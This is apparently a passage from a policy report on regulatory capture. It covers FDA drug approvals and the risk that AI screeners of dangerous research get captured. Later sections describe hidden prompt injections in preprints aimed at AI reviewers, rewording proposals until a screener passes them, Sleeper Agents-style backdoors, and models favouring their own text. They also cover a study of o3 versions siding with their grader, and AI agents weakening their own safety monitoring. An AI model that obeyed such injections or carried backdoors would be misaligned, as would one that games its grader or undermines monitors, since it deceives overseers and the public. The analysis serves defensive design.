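2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused much of the shift.

The shift must also be consistent or repeated, so one bad decision is not enough.

People disagree about what the public interest is, but in an interview with ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the laws Congress has passed as a yardstick. US law requires substantial evidence that a drug works, so a run of approvals without it would count as a shift away from the public interest. A research operator could give outsiders a similar yardstick by publishing its definition of danger and its threshold.

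The third requirement is the hardest to meet, since companies rarely write down that they mean to harm the public. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* objects that perhaps no case meets the whole test without controversy. Carpenter and Moss say the closest American case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, and that even there the proof of industry action is incomplete. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, because they think false accusations are more common. That is reasonable for an accusation, but someone designing a new gatekeeper can act on much weaker evidence. Precautions such as recording meetings with applicants take little effort, so little is lost if nobody ever tries to influence the reviewers.

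Firms can also capture a regulator to weaken its rules rather than to shut out rivals, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Their examples include federal bank regulators that ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. In research, established laboratories might press for costly requirements that only they can meet, which would be capture of Stigler's kind. Corrosive capture might occur if universities persuaded the operator to narrow its definition of danger.

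Neither kind of capture has to be complete. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulator than without it, and they suspect that weak capture is fairly common. Abolishing the regulator makes sense only when capture is strong, and if the capture is corrosive, replacing the regulator with a tougher one may be better.

### Fees from the industry

Fees from regulated companies covered nearly 51% of the FDA's 2026 budget, a record, according to the National Law Review. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) reports that fee revenue rose by more than 30% between 2021 and 2026, while taxpayer funding rose by about 2%. The fee for a drug application with clinical data was $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*.

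A company pays the FDA to review its drug whether or not the drug is approved, so the fee is not a payment for approval. Companies also pay about $400,000 a year for drugs already on the market. But Congress decides how much the FDA may collect in total, so approving one more drug adds little to the agency's budget.

The industry's main leverage comes every five years, when the programme expires unless Congress renews it. POGO's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached* describes how the FDA and the companies negotiate the terms before each renewal, including a letter in which the agency commits to goals. Carpenter told POGO that no other agency lets the industry it regulates shape the agenda so much. The current programme ends in September 2027. In the latest talks, according to the FDA's minutes, the companies wanted slower growth in fees and more accountability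 for how the agency spends them. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* reports that the two sides' proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 came out in August 2026.

Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), an opinion piece by a Harvard law student, argues that this bargaining has affected the standard of proof as well as the timetable. In the 2012 round, companies got the FDA to agree to consider evidence from outside the usual controlled trials. Critics said such evidence was easier to manipulate. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade group, replies that fees pay for more reviewers and safety specialists, and do not change safety standards or force the agency to take shortcuts.

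In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues compared the effects of funding the FDA through company fees and through taxes. They found that reviews became faster because the FDA had more staff, whichever source paid for them. This counts against the idea that reviewers hurry to please whoever pays them, but the study did not test whether bargaining with companies over fees changed what the agency accepts as proof. Fees clearly give companies a say in how the FDA works. Apart from the disputed evidence about deadlines, there is weaker evidence that fees lead the agency to approve worse drugs.

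### Staff who leave and advisers with financial ties

A reviewer who hopes to work for a drug company might avoid offending one. In *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers* (2016), Bien and Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the industry. The advocacy group CEPR says that all but one of the FDA's former commissioners since the 1980s later worked for drug companies.

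These counts show an opportunity for influence, but they don't compare the decisions of reviewers who left with those of reviewers who stayed. The prospect of an industry job could even make reviewers stricter, because a company that wants help with difficult applications may prefer to hire someone known for finding their flaws. Many reviewers would move to industry anyway, since few people outside the industry and the agency know how to review a cancer drug.

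The evidence on outside advisers is better because their votes are public. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Pham-Kanter studied the votes of nearly 1,400 advisers between 1997 and 2011. Compared with advisers who had no financial ties, those with a tie only to the company whose product was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it, and those who sat on that company's advisory board had about five times the odds. Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such tendency.

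Part of this gap may exist because companies recruit experts who already believe in their drugs. The effect of conflicts of interest on decisions also seems to have been small. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) recounted votes from meetings held between 2001 and 2004, leaving out advisers with conflicts. Support for the drugs usually fell, but no majority changed sides. A research operator might see a larger effect, because a proposal on an obscure virus may have only two or three qualified reviewers.

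### Shared habits of thought

Regulators can also come to see problems as the industry does, without anyone offering them anything. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because the older it grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as evidence of capture, only shows what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

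This channel, known as cultural capture, is the hardest to test. FDA reviewers and company scientists trained in the same fields and meet often, so they would share many assumptions even if no company tried to influence anyone. Carpenter and Moss count shared assumptions as capture only if firms deliberately cultivated them for their own gain and the public lost as a result. A panel of virologists judging virology might underrate its dangers for innocent reasons. The public would face the same risk as if the panel had been captured, but rules about money and jobs would not reduce it.

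### Aducanumab

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because an early analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, one trial showed that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, while the other showed no benefit. About 40% of patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain, usually without serious symptoms.

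In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether they could reasonably treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency's own statisticians were also unconvinced. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, reasoning that it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and that this was reasonably likely to help them. The FDA had told the advisers that it was not using amyloid as evidence that the drug worked, so they never voted on that argument. Three of them resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

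*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, a December 2022 report by the staff of two House committees, found that the FDA and Biogen had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in one year, and that the agency had not kept proper records of them all. The FDA and Biogen also spent months writing a joint briefing document for the agency's advisers, who normally get a separate document from each. The FDA considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks of review.

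The FDA answered that it had based its decision on the science and that talking often with companies is part of its job. Its internal review acknowledged that the cooperation had in some respects gone beyond the norm, but found nothing improper. Two other drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, later slowed decline modestly in large trials, which gave the scientific argument some support. Those results do not show that aducanumab works, and Biogen gave the drug up in 2024 without completing the trial meant to confirm a benefit.

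The industry's action, one part of the three-part test, is well documented. Biogen lobbied hard for approval, and the joint document let it help shape how the FDA presented the evidence to its own advisers. There was also a shift, judged by the usual requirement for substantial evidence. It is less clear that Biogen's action caused the shift, because patients' groups were also pressing for approval and the officials in charge may simply have believed in the drug. A single approval also cannot show a consistent pattern. The aducanumab case is strong evidence that a company got too close to a review, but weaker evidence that the industry had captured the agency.

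### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, missed the main goal of its largest trial. FDA reviewers wrote that the data did not satisfactorily show a benefit across all ages or in patients who could no longer walk, but a senior official overruled them in 2024 and widened the approval. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, observers cite this as evidence of industry influence. But families of boys with the disease had also campaigned for the drug, and the official could have yielded to their pressure alone.

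In July 2025, after two teenage patients died of liver failure, the FDA asked the maker, Sarepta, to stop all shipments. Ten days later it let shipments resume for patients who could still walk. The next day, Vinay Prasad, the official responsible for gene therapies, left the agency after public attacks by the conservative activist Laura Loomer and others. He returned less than two weeks later. In November the agency restricted the approval and added its most serious warning to the label. The pressure on Prasad was mostly public and political, and it did not prevent the stricter label.

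A second dispute concerns vouchers that the FDA introduced in June 2025. The agency promises a decision within one or two months for drugs that serve national priorities, including lower prices. That November it announced vouchers for two weight-loss drugs on the day their makers agreed price cuts with the White House. If a company can earn a faster review by pleasing the president, the agency's decisions begin to serve a purpose other than judging drugs. But in this case the government may have been using the agency to pressure the companies, whereas capture usually means that companies influence the agency.

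The same month, George Tidmarsh, the head of the FDA's drug centre, resigned while the health department was looking into his conduct. The drug company Aurinia had accused him in a lawsuit of using his office to pursue a grudge against its chairman. Tidmarsh disputed this and said he had lost his job for questioning whether the vouchers were legal. The allegation is relevant to research because a reviewer may have to judge a professional rival, though neither side's account involves an industry capturing its regulator.

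The Petrie-Flom Center also points to the administration's layoffs of nearly 3,500 FDA employees in 2025. The layoffs show that industry fees do not protect the agency from politicians. They may well weaken its reviews, but they don't fit the definition of corrosive capture, because drug companies want fast reviews and had little obvious reason to seek the layoffs.

### How a neutral regulator can favour large firms

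Large, established drug companies tend to get faster approvals than small ones. Stigler's followers would see this as a sign of capture. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) built a mathematical model in which the same pattern appears even though no firm has political influence or makes better products than its competitors.

The regulator in the model revises its estimate of how dangerous a drug is as trial results come in. As in Carpenter's later history of the FDA, a bad approval does lasting damage to the regulator's reputation, and patients who want the drug put pressure on the regulator not to wait. The regulator therefore approves the drug once the estimated danger falls below a limit. The limit is strict at first, when there is much left to learn, and loosens as the uncertainty shrinks.

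The first advantage large firms have is that the regulator knows them better. Some firms make safer drugs than others, and the regulator learns which ones from their earlier products. In the model, uncertainty about a firm (measured as a variance) starts at 1 and falls to 1/(1 + *M*) after *M* approved drugs, so nine approvals cut it to a tenth. With less left to learn, the regulator has less reason to wait. A familiar firm can therefore get faster approval than an unknown one, even if its safety record is somewhat worse than average.

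The second advantage goes to the first drug for a disease. Carpenter assumes that patients stop pressing the regulator once they have a treatment that helps. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and each new drug helps half of the patients whom earlier drugs haven't helped. The first drug helps 50,000, the second 25,000 and the third 12,500, so the pressure to approve falls with each drug and later drugs wait longer. Large firms gain from this if they can afford to enter new markets first.

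Both advantages depend on simplifying assumptions. The model takes the flow of applications as given, and the regulator knows how well each drug works and is uncertain only about its danger. Carpenter argues that the results would still hold under some more realistic assumptions, such as imperfect learning, but might not if the regulator never revised its first impression of a firm.

Carpenter also proposed ways to tell the model from capture. If familiarity explains large firms' advantage, the advantage should shrink or vanish among firms that have submitted the same number of drugs. The model also predicts that the head start for a first drug depends on how well patients, rather than producers, are organised. Earlier studies had found that firms with more staff and more applications got faster approvals, which fits both the model and capture. The paper therefore shows that a neutral regulator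 could produce the pattern, but not that the FDA was neutral. Both explanations can be true, since a firm with political influence gains even more from entering a market first.

A research operator would face the same problem. It would soon know a university that submits 50 proposals a year much better than a small company that submits one, and might reasonably approve the university's work faster. Making the operator independent of politicians and industry would not remove the university's advantage.

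### How strategic applicants shift the errors

In Carpenter and Ting's model, firms choose what to submit by guessing how the regulator will respond. Each firm privately knows whether its product looks strong or weak, and can run up to two tests whose results the regulator also sees. A strong product meets the regulator's standard after one successful test, while a weak one needs two. Carpenter and Ting assume that tests are cheaper for large firms, which have more experience and can spread their costs.

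When a firm submits after one success, the regulator refuses more often if further testing would have been expensive, because the firm may be submitting early to save money on a weak product. If testing is cheap, the firm has less reason to do this, and the regulator is more trusting. The reasoning reverses after a long series of tests. A firm that kept paying for expensive tests after a failure probably believed in its product, while running cheap tests reveals little about what the firm believes.

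| | More false approvals among | More false rejections among |
|---|---|---|
| **Products submitted after little testing** | Large firms | Small firms |
| **Products submitted after long testing** | Small firms | Large firms |

The regulator has no favourites in this model. Its errors fall unevenly because the same submission means different things from different firms.

Carpenter and Ting tested the predictions about false approvals on two sets of FDA-approved drugs. For 196 drugs from 1976 to 1985, they counted the lines of serious warnings added to the label after approval. For 1,071 more recent drugs, they checked whether another highly developed country had later withdrawn the drug, and found that 6.1% had been withdrawn. They measured a firm's size by how many experimental drugs it had previously developed.

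Among larger firms with long testing, more experience went with fewer false approvals in both sets. This supports the less obvious of the model's two predictions about false approvals. The opposite prediction, for short testing, held clearly only in one group of 18 drugs. The measures are also indirect, since a new warning may reflect a risk that nobody could have found before approval.

### Unequal approval rates

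In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (in Carpenter and Moss, 2014), Carpenter complains that researchers have often treated a match between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes as proof of capture. Approval rates can mislead. Suppose large institutes have safety offices that drop their riskiest ideas, so only 5% of the proposals they submit are too dangerous to allow, compared with 15% at small institutes, which have no such offices. A gatekeeper that judged every proposal correctly would approve 95% of proposals from large institutes and 85% from small ones, so small institutes would face three times the refusal rate without any favouritism.

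Equal approval rates can be just as misleading. If large institutes learn that the gatekeeper is lenient with them, they may stop dropping risky ideas, until 15% of their proposals are too dangerous. If the gatekeeper refuses only two-thirds of those, it approves 90% of the large institutes' proposals. If 10% of small institutes' proposals are too dangerous and the gatekeeper refuses all of them, it approves 90% of theirs too, and comparing the two rates would not reveal the leniency.

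To find capture, an investigator would have to compare decisions on proposals with similar evidence of danger, then look for what the favoured group did to get better treatment. The House investigators could do part of this for aducanumab because they had the power to demand emails and internal documents. But records of some contacts between the FDA and Biogen were missing, so the investigators could not say how many there had been.

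## How an AI screener could be captured

A company that wants to sway a drug review has to influence many people over months, and some of them may object. By contrast, one official can rewrite an AI screener's instructions in minutes, and the change affects every proposal it screens from then on. In the best-documented case so far, US officials used ChatGPT to pick out humanities grants the government had already awarded. They were looking for political content rather than danger, but they used it much as an operator would use a screener.

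### From prompt to cancellation

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds work in subjects such as history and literature. Normally, expert panels review each application, the staff and an advisory council make recommendations, and the head of the agency decides (Judge Colleen McMahon, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a broad label for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination. NEH staff then rated grants awarded since 2021 by their connection to DEI and related subjects, as high, medium, low or "not applicable".

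In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. Neither had worked in the humanities or managed grants, and neither read the grant applications. Fox instead gave ChatGPT short descriptions of 1,162 grants that the staff had rated "not applicable", according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief from one of the groups that later sued. His prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and testified that he didn't know how the model understood the term.

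Fox combined the grants ChatGPT had flagged with those the staff had linked to DEI, producing a list of 1,057. He and Cavanaugh then added about 400 other grants from President Biden's term that did not seem to fit the new administration's priorities. They kept only about 40, including one for the papers of George Washington.

The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the list. On April 1 he asked the two men to keep grants whose stated reasons showed no link to DEI, but he conceded that the decision was theirs. They refused. Fox sent the cancellations himself, from an address outside the agency's usual email system and with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Canceling the more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, had taken about three weeks.

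Many of the flags made little sense. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum's plan to display a whale skeleton because the exhibit would be "inclusive". It flagged the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany for celebrating Dutch colonial culture, and an edition of ancient Roman laws for helping people understand Roman history. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a North Carolina museum that wanted new heating and cooling equipment to protect its collections. ChatGPT flagged the grant on the grounds that better preservation would give "diverse audiences" more access. The museum had already begun the work when DOGE cancelled the grant, and it recovered about 70% of the award.

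The flags were also inconsistent. Rogelberg counted 11 grants for this kind of equipment, of which ChatGPT flagged two.

ChatGPT was not the main cause of the cancellations. Fox and Cavanaugh cancelled about 400 grants that neither ChatGPT nor the staff had linked to DEI, so they might well have cancelled most of the others without ChatGPT. It let them work through more than a thousand grants quickly and gave them a written reason for each one it flagged.

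### The ruling of May 7, 2026

Scholarly societies, an authors' group and individual grant holders sued, and McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful for three reasons. The officials had violated the First Amendment by choosing which grants to cancel based on the views they associated with each grant. They had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion and sex to make those choices. Congress had also never given DOGE the power to cancel the agency's grants.

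The government argued that any sorting of the grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". She compared the argument to a lawyer blaming software for the invented cases that fill a brief he filed. Officials had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers as their own. The government could not name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

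This defence would probably also fail for an operator that refused a project on a screener's advice, particularly if nobody had checked the advice. But the decision comes from one trial court and concerns political viewpoints, so it doesn't settle how courts would treat an honest mistake about a project's danger.

The government would still have lost its case with more accurate software. McMahon held that it made no difference whether a grant really concerned DEI, because officials had cancelled it for seeming to. Similarly, a screener can make few errors by its own definition of dangerous research and still be captured, if someone has skewed that definition.

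The public learned about the prompt only because of the lawsuit. A grant holder who did not sue would have seen only a form letter. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to. Some officials had also used a messaging app that automatically deleted their messages.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices but did not order it to pay the money immediately. An order in July 2025 had already paused the cancellations and stopped the agency from giving the funds to anyone else (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*). The day after the final ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal (Collins, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, 2026). The plaintiffs had separately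 appealed over the closing of NEH offices and programmes, and a hearing was set for May 29 (American Council of Learned Societies, *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*, 2026).

The case meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Congress had told the agency to support work that reflects the country's diversity, and officials deliberately moved policy sharply the other way. But no industry gained from the change, and the president's supporters could call it democratic control. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. The process is harder to defend, because the official Congress had put in charge could not overrule the list and did not know how Fox had made it.

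### The text tool at the National Institutes of Health

NIH routinely runs a similar check. NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’* describes guidance that requires staff to run a "computational text analysis tool" on new and existing grants to find terms that may conflict with the administration's priorities. A person reviews any grant the tool flags. If the reviewer agrees that there is a conflict, NIH withholds new money from the project until the scientists resolve it.

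Government Executive's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’* quotes an unnamed NIH programme director who said in spring 2026 that staff had never received the list of terms. The director and some colleagues were compiling their own list from grants that had run into trouble, and it included gender, racism, climate change and vaccine acceptance. The director did not know who made the final decision on a flagged grant. An NIH spokesperson did not answer that question but said that funding depends on scientific merit, public health priorities, available money and federal requirements.

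NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in August 2025, before the guidance, that there was no list of "banned words". That may be literally true, since a flagged word leads to a review rather than an automatic refusal. The guidance also gives a scientific reason for some changes, asking researchers to replace terms such as "health equity" with concepts they can measure. But a spokesman for the health department would not tell NOTUS who built the tool, which terms it flags or whether it uses AI. If someone added a word to the list, applicants and most NIH staff would see more grants delayed but would not know why.

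### Who writes the definition

A small change in wording can reverse the result for a large share of proposals, even if the model stays the same. If Sharma and colleagues had required all three kinds of concern for a flag, instead of any one, the number of flags would have dropped from 232 to 13.

Universities would gain from a narrow definition of danger, because more of their projects would pass. A large laboratory might prefer a broad one with an exemption for facilities like its own. Politicians could use the definition to stop research they dislike, as they did with the humanities grants.

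Outsiders can see a change in what counts as dangerous if the operator publishes the full definition, including the instructions it gives the model. Otherwise they would see only that refusals had risen in one subject, which could also happen if the proposals had become more dangerous. The definition is the point of control with the best evidence. Fox had the power to define DEI but left it to ChatGPT, and its reasons were loose enough to cover almost anything.

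### Who chooses the training examples

If a screener learns from past decisions, the people who select and label those decisions can change its behaviour without changing any written rule. For example, if the operator labels a proposal dangerous only when every panel member agrees, one lenient member can clear any proposal, and the screener may remain lenient long after that member has left. Established laboratories would probably gain most, since many of the available experts work or trained there.

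If an AI screener were captured, its published definition of dangerous research would stay the same, but similar proposals would start to get different scores. An investigator could look for this by changing one detail of a proposal, such as the name of the laboratory, and comparing the scores. A difference would show bias but wouldn't prove capture, because the bias could come from a blind spot that honest experts share.

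There seems to be no public case of anyone choosing a research screener's training examples to favour a particular group, so the evidence here is indirect. If the *Washington Post* is right about the tuberculosis suspensions, political pressure can affect the kind of record that an operator might use for training.

### Who sets the threshold

Raising the threshold helps applicants, and lowering it protects an operator that fears blame. Either change affects every applicant, so people are likely to notice. A captured operator would attract less notice by making exceptions for the applicants it favours.

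Suppose the operator raises the threshold from 0.1% to 1% for institutions it calls "trusted", and 40 more of their projects pass, with an average 0.4% chance of being dangerous. With the losses used earlier, approving these projects has an expected loss of about 3,200 lives, compared with about 800 for refusing them. But there is an 85% chance that none of the 40 is dangerous. The trusted institutions would then have a perfect record, which the operator could use to justify the exception.

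To find an exception made for favoured projects, an outsider would need to see the screener's risk estimates as well as its decisions. The favoured projects would be approved with risk estimates that got other applicants refused. The operator might have an honest reason for this, such as better containment, but that should already have lowered the estimate.

In the humanities case, the words "at all" set a very low threshold, because almost any project relates to diversity in some way. The risk of a secret exception for favoured applicants is so far only theoretical. Carpenter's model of drug approval shows how a regulator's familiarity with an applicant can produce similar leniency without capture.

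### Who supplies the model

An operator that uses a company's model over the internet may not know when the company changes it. The model's behavior can change a lot under the same product name, even if nobody intends harm. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave GPT-4 the same questions in March and June 2023, and its accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%.

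A supplier could also deliberately change a model to please an important customer, or because its government told it to. If the operator regularly retested the model on the same set of past proposals, it would notice a general shift, but it would probably miss a change that affected only one kind of applicant.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that such a hidden change is technically possible. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A supplier could in principle use a laboratory's name as the trigger instead of a year, but there is no public evidence that any supplier has done anything like this to a screener.

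The supplier can also withdraw the model. When US export controls led Anthropic to take Fable offline for weeks, any office that relied on it for screening would have had to stop work or switch to a model that scores differently. An open model that the operator runs on its own computers avoids both sudden withdrawal and unseen updates, but it still contains anything the developer built in before release.

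### AI companies that judge AI research

The conflict of interest is greater when the research is about AI itself. The companies that make the most capable models also do much of the research that a screener for dangerous AI work would examine. If the operator used one company's model, that model would judge proposals from its own maker and from that company's rivals.

The company could benefit from delaying rivals' projects even if none were refused. AI models become outdated so quickly that a 90-day review could use up 20% to 30% of a rival model's useful life. If the screener sent rivals' proposals to closer review slightly more often, the company would gain time, and each referral would look like reasonable caution. The company might also learn its rivals' plans if it could read the proposals that passed through its servers.

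No study seems to have measured whether AI screeners favour their makers in this way. The nearest evidence is that FDA advisers were more likely to vote for a product if they had financial ties only to its maker. A model has no financial stake, but its maker chooses its training and could pass on a preference without meaning to. For example, staff who believe their company's safety methods are the best may train the model on documents that argue for those methods.

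An operator could test for favouritism by submitting the same proposal under different companies' names. The test would miss some favouritism, because a model might recognise its maker's research from the methods or vocabulary, even under another name. A second company's model is a useful check if the two companies are rivals, since each has a reason to be strict with the other, but it is less useful if both would gain from keeping out a newcomer.

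Most biologists do not compete with AI companies, so this conflict of interest matters much less for the bird flu project. A conflict is still possible, though, because the supplier may sell other products to the university whose proposal its model is screening.

### Applicants who write for the screener

Applicants can influence a screener without controlling it. The NIH programme director told Government Executive that when a phrase such as "diverse perspectives" was flagged, either staff could write a justification for the word "diverse" or the scientist could change the phrase to "various perspectives". Changing the phrase clears the flag but leaves the research the same. NIH's guidance requires staff to renegotiate the substance of a project and not just its wording, but a tool that searches for terms can't detect whether the substance has changed.

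A scientist could disguise a dangerous experiment by describing a plan to make a virus more transmissible as a study of "host adaptation". A language model should be harder to fool than a word search, because it can recognise an experiment from its methods. But it may also follow instructions in the text it reads. In 2025 *Nikkei Asia* found 17 preprints with hidden messages for AI reviewers, including instructions to write only positive reviews. The messages were in white text or tiny print, so a human reader would not normally see them.

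Repeated attempts can also defeat a screener. Suppose it wrongly passes 5% of dangerous proposals, and an applicant keeps rewording one until it gets through. If each version has an independent 5% chance, the chance of success after *n* versions is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If a screener had a 5% chance of passing each reworded version of a dangerous proposal, and its decisions were independent, the chance that at least one version would pass would be 51% after 14 versions and 90% after 45. The decisions would not be fully independent, because a screener that recognises the danger in one version will often recognise it in the next. But an applicant could generate hundreds of versions with a chatbot. If the screener runs on a publicly available model, the applicant could test them privately and submit only one that passes, and the operator would see a single harmless-looking proposal.

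Large institutions would probably gain most from learning what an AI screener passes, since they can pay people to do it. This becomes a form of capture if their risky projects regularly pass while similar ones from small laboratories fail, even if nobody at the organization running the screener has done anything wrong.

The NIH case suggests that secrecy is a poor defence. Staff began to reconstruct the hidden list, and scientists who wanted to comply had no reliable way to do so. An operator could publish its definition of danger and keep only the exact prompt and its test cases secret. It should also ask for details that are hard to disguise, such as the planned genetic changes, and compare each new proposal with the applicant's earlier versions.

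### Models that favour text like their own

Some applicants might gain an advantage by writing their applications with the same model that screens them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had language models compare summaries of news articles written by themselves, by other models and by people. The models tended to rate their own summaries higher, even when human readers judged the summaries equally good. When the researchers trained a model to recognise its own writing better, its bias towards that writing also grew.

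If an AI screener is slightly more lenient towards proposals drafted with its own model, laboratories that use that model would have an advantage. The model's supplier would also gain, because applicants would have a reason to buy its product. An outsider would see only that some laboratories had higher approval rates, and might attribute this to better research.

But the experiment measured preferences about quality, and a screener that finds a text clear and well written will not necessarily judge the project safe. A clear description might even make a danger easier to spot. *TASTE* could not have detected this kind of favouritism because a single model wrote all its proposals. An operator could test for it by having several models rewrite the same proposal and checking whether the estimated danger changes.

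### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a person or another program) scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model trained this way to screen research might learn to estimate danger, or it might learn to give the answers its grader scores highly. Its answers can be identical in both cases until the grader makes a mistake.

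*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether a model sides with its grader or with its users or developers when they want different things. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

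Whoever grades the screener's answers could gain more influence over it than the people who write its instructions. Suppose its instructions are to consider only danger, but the officials who grade its answers dislike research from a certain country. The screener might learn to refuse that research and cite danger as the reason each time. It would also do well in the operator's tests if the same officials marked them.

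Nobody has yet shown this effect in a research screener, so it is still a prediction. The experiment used beliefs that the researchers had planted, and its model had no safety training, which may have made it more sycophantic than one that a company would sell.

McMahon suspected something similar in the humanities case. She wrote that it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants and had supplied them. The heating and cooling grants are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because ChatGPT answered no for nine of the 11. The prompt asked whether a project related "at all" to an undefined term, which could have produced most of the strange flags even if ChatGPT had not tailored its answers to what the officials wanted.

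AI agents at OpenAI have weakened their own safety monitoring, so an operator should not let a screener change its own settings or records.

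## Combining reviewers, hearing appeals and auditing decisions

An operator that doesn't fully trust its screener can have someone else check the same proposals. How much this helps depends on whether one reviewer can approve a project alone and whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares a "hierarchy", in which a project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it, with a "polyarchy", in which either reviewer can approve it alone. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 10% of dangerous projects and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, a dangerous project gets through only when both reviewers miss the danger, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, but a harmless project is approved only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

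| | Dangerous projects approved | Harmless projects refused |
|---|---|---|
| **One reviewer** | 10% | 10% |
| **Two, and both must approve** | 1% | 19% |
| **Two, and either may approve** | 19% | 1% |
| **Three, and the majority decides** | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| **Two who always make the same mistakes** | 10% | 10% |

*Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, by the political scientist Heimann (1993), presents a theory of reliable organisations that covers both errors and applies it to NASA before and after the accident. His later book, *Acceptable Risks*, compared NASA with the FDA's handling of AIDS drugs. Politicians had told both agencies to avoid accidents without holding up progress. Adding another sign-off after a disaster makes the next one less likely, but it also grounds more flights that would have gone well.

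Sah and Stiglitz found that the choice between the two arrangements depends on what the operator should do when the reviewers disagree. If it should refuse the project, both reviewers must approve; otherwise one approval is enough, and having a second reviewer read an approved project wastes time.

With the error rates above, if two reviewers disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the chance that the proposal is dangerous stays what it was before they read it. In the earlier example, a flagged proposal had about a 1.9% chance of being dangerous and the threshold for refusal was 0.1%, so both reviewers should have to approve it. Approval from one mediocre reviewer lowers the chance to 0.2%, which is still too high, but approval from a second lowers it to about 0.02%. An unflagged proposal has a 0.005% chance of being dangerous, and a single objection raises that to only 0.05%, so one objection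 should not stop the project.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

All of this depends on independence. If each reviewer is wrong a share *e* of the time and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both are wrong together in a share

*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

of cases. With *e* at 10%, that is 1% when the errors are unrelated and 10% when they always coincide.

The errors of today's best AI models are far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By a standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) for *n* judges whose errors have average correlation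 *ρ*, the three models provided about as much statistical information as 1.4 independent judges.

If two AI reviewers with 10% error rates made errors on dangerous research that were this strongly correlated, 6% of dangerous projects would get both reviewers' approval, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. A flagged project that both approved would still have about a 0.13% chance of being dangerous, slightly over the threshold. Two approvals could justify overturning a flag only if the correlation were below about 0.38 and the reviewers' errors were unrelated to those of the screener that raised it.

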